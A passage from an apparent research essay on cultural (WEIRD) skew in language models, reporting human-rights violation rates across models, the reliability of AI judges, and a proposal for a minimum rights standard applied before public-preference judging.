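| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. For example, some models agreed with the statement "a husband should always know where his wife is".

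The 2% to 4% figure matches the percentage-point gap between these two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. Qwen's violation rate was only 0.1 points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was more Western than GPT-4, and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher. Under the ASEAN declaration, both had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had the fewest under all four documents, which could reflect its general ability or its safety training. Because there are only five models and they differ in many ways, the figures are weak evidence that reducing WEIRD skew itself causes violations.

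The measurement also relies on AI judges, whose own skew could affect what they count as a violation. Their verdicts matched the final human labels in 91% of a sample of 150. But the two authors who first labelled the sample disagreed on 12% of it, mainly about gender equality and discrimination. For instance, they disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference.

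A judge that faithfully applied the majority's view in some countries could favour responses that excuse violence. In Tajikistan, only 23% of World Values Survey respondents said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand.

One reply is that fidelity to the authoring public and a minimum standard of rights can be separate requirements. The judge would first reject any response that violates any of a short list of rights, whatever the public prefers, and then choose among the rest as the public would. Both responses about the job abroad would pass because they leave the daughter free to go, and the judge would then choose between them using the public's understanding of respect. A response that advised her parents to hide her passport would fail.

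This arrangement would protect rights better than leaving a WEIRD skew in place. The skew does not guarantee that a model will respect rights, and it also affects choices that involve no rights, such as whether an uncle should join a family discussion.

The minimum standard would still need interpretation. Zhou and colleagues expect building human rights principles into a model through Constitutional AI may only partly resolve the conflict. Rights are written principles too, and when He and colleagues tested five judges, a rule about equality was among those the judges disagreed on most. A strongly individualist judge might decide that even advising the daughter to wait for a blessing violates her freedom, in which case the skew would return through the judge's interpretation of rights.

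The choice of document also matters, since the African Charter gives more weight to collective rights than the Universal Declaration. A list of specific prohibitions, such as bans on advising someone to use violence or confine another person, would leave the judge less room for interpretation than a general commitment to dignity. Developers could also record every pair that the minimum standard decided and have members of the authoring public review a sample to see how often the judge overruled them on matters they consider open.
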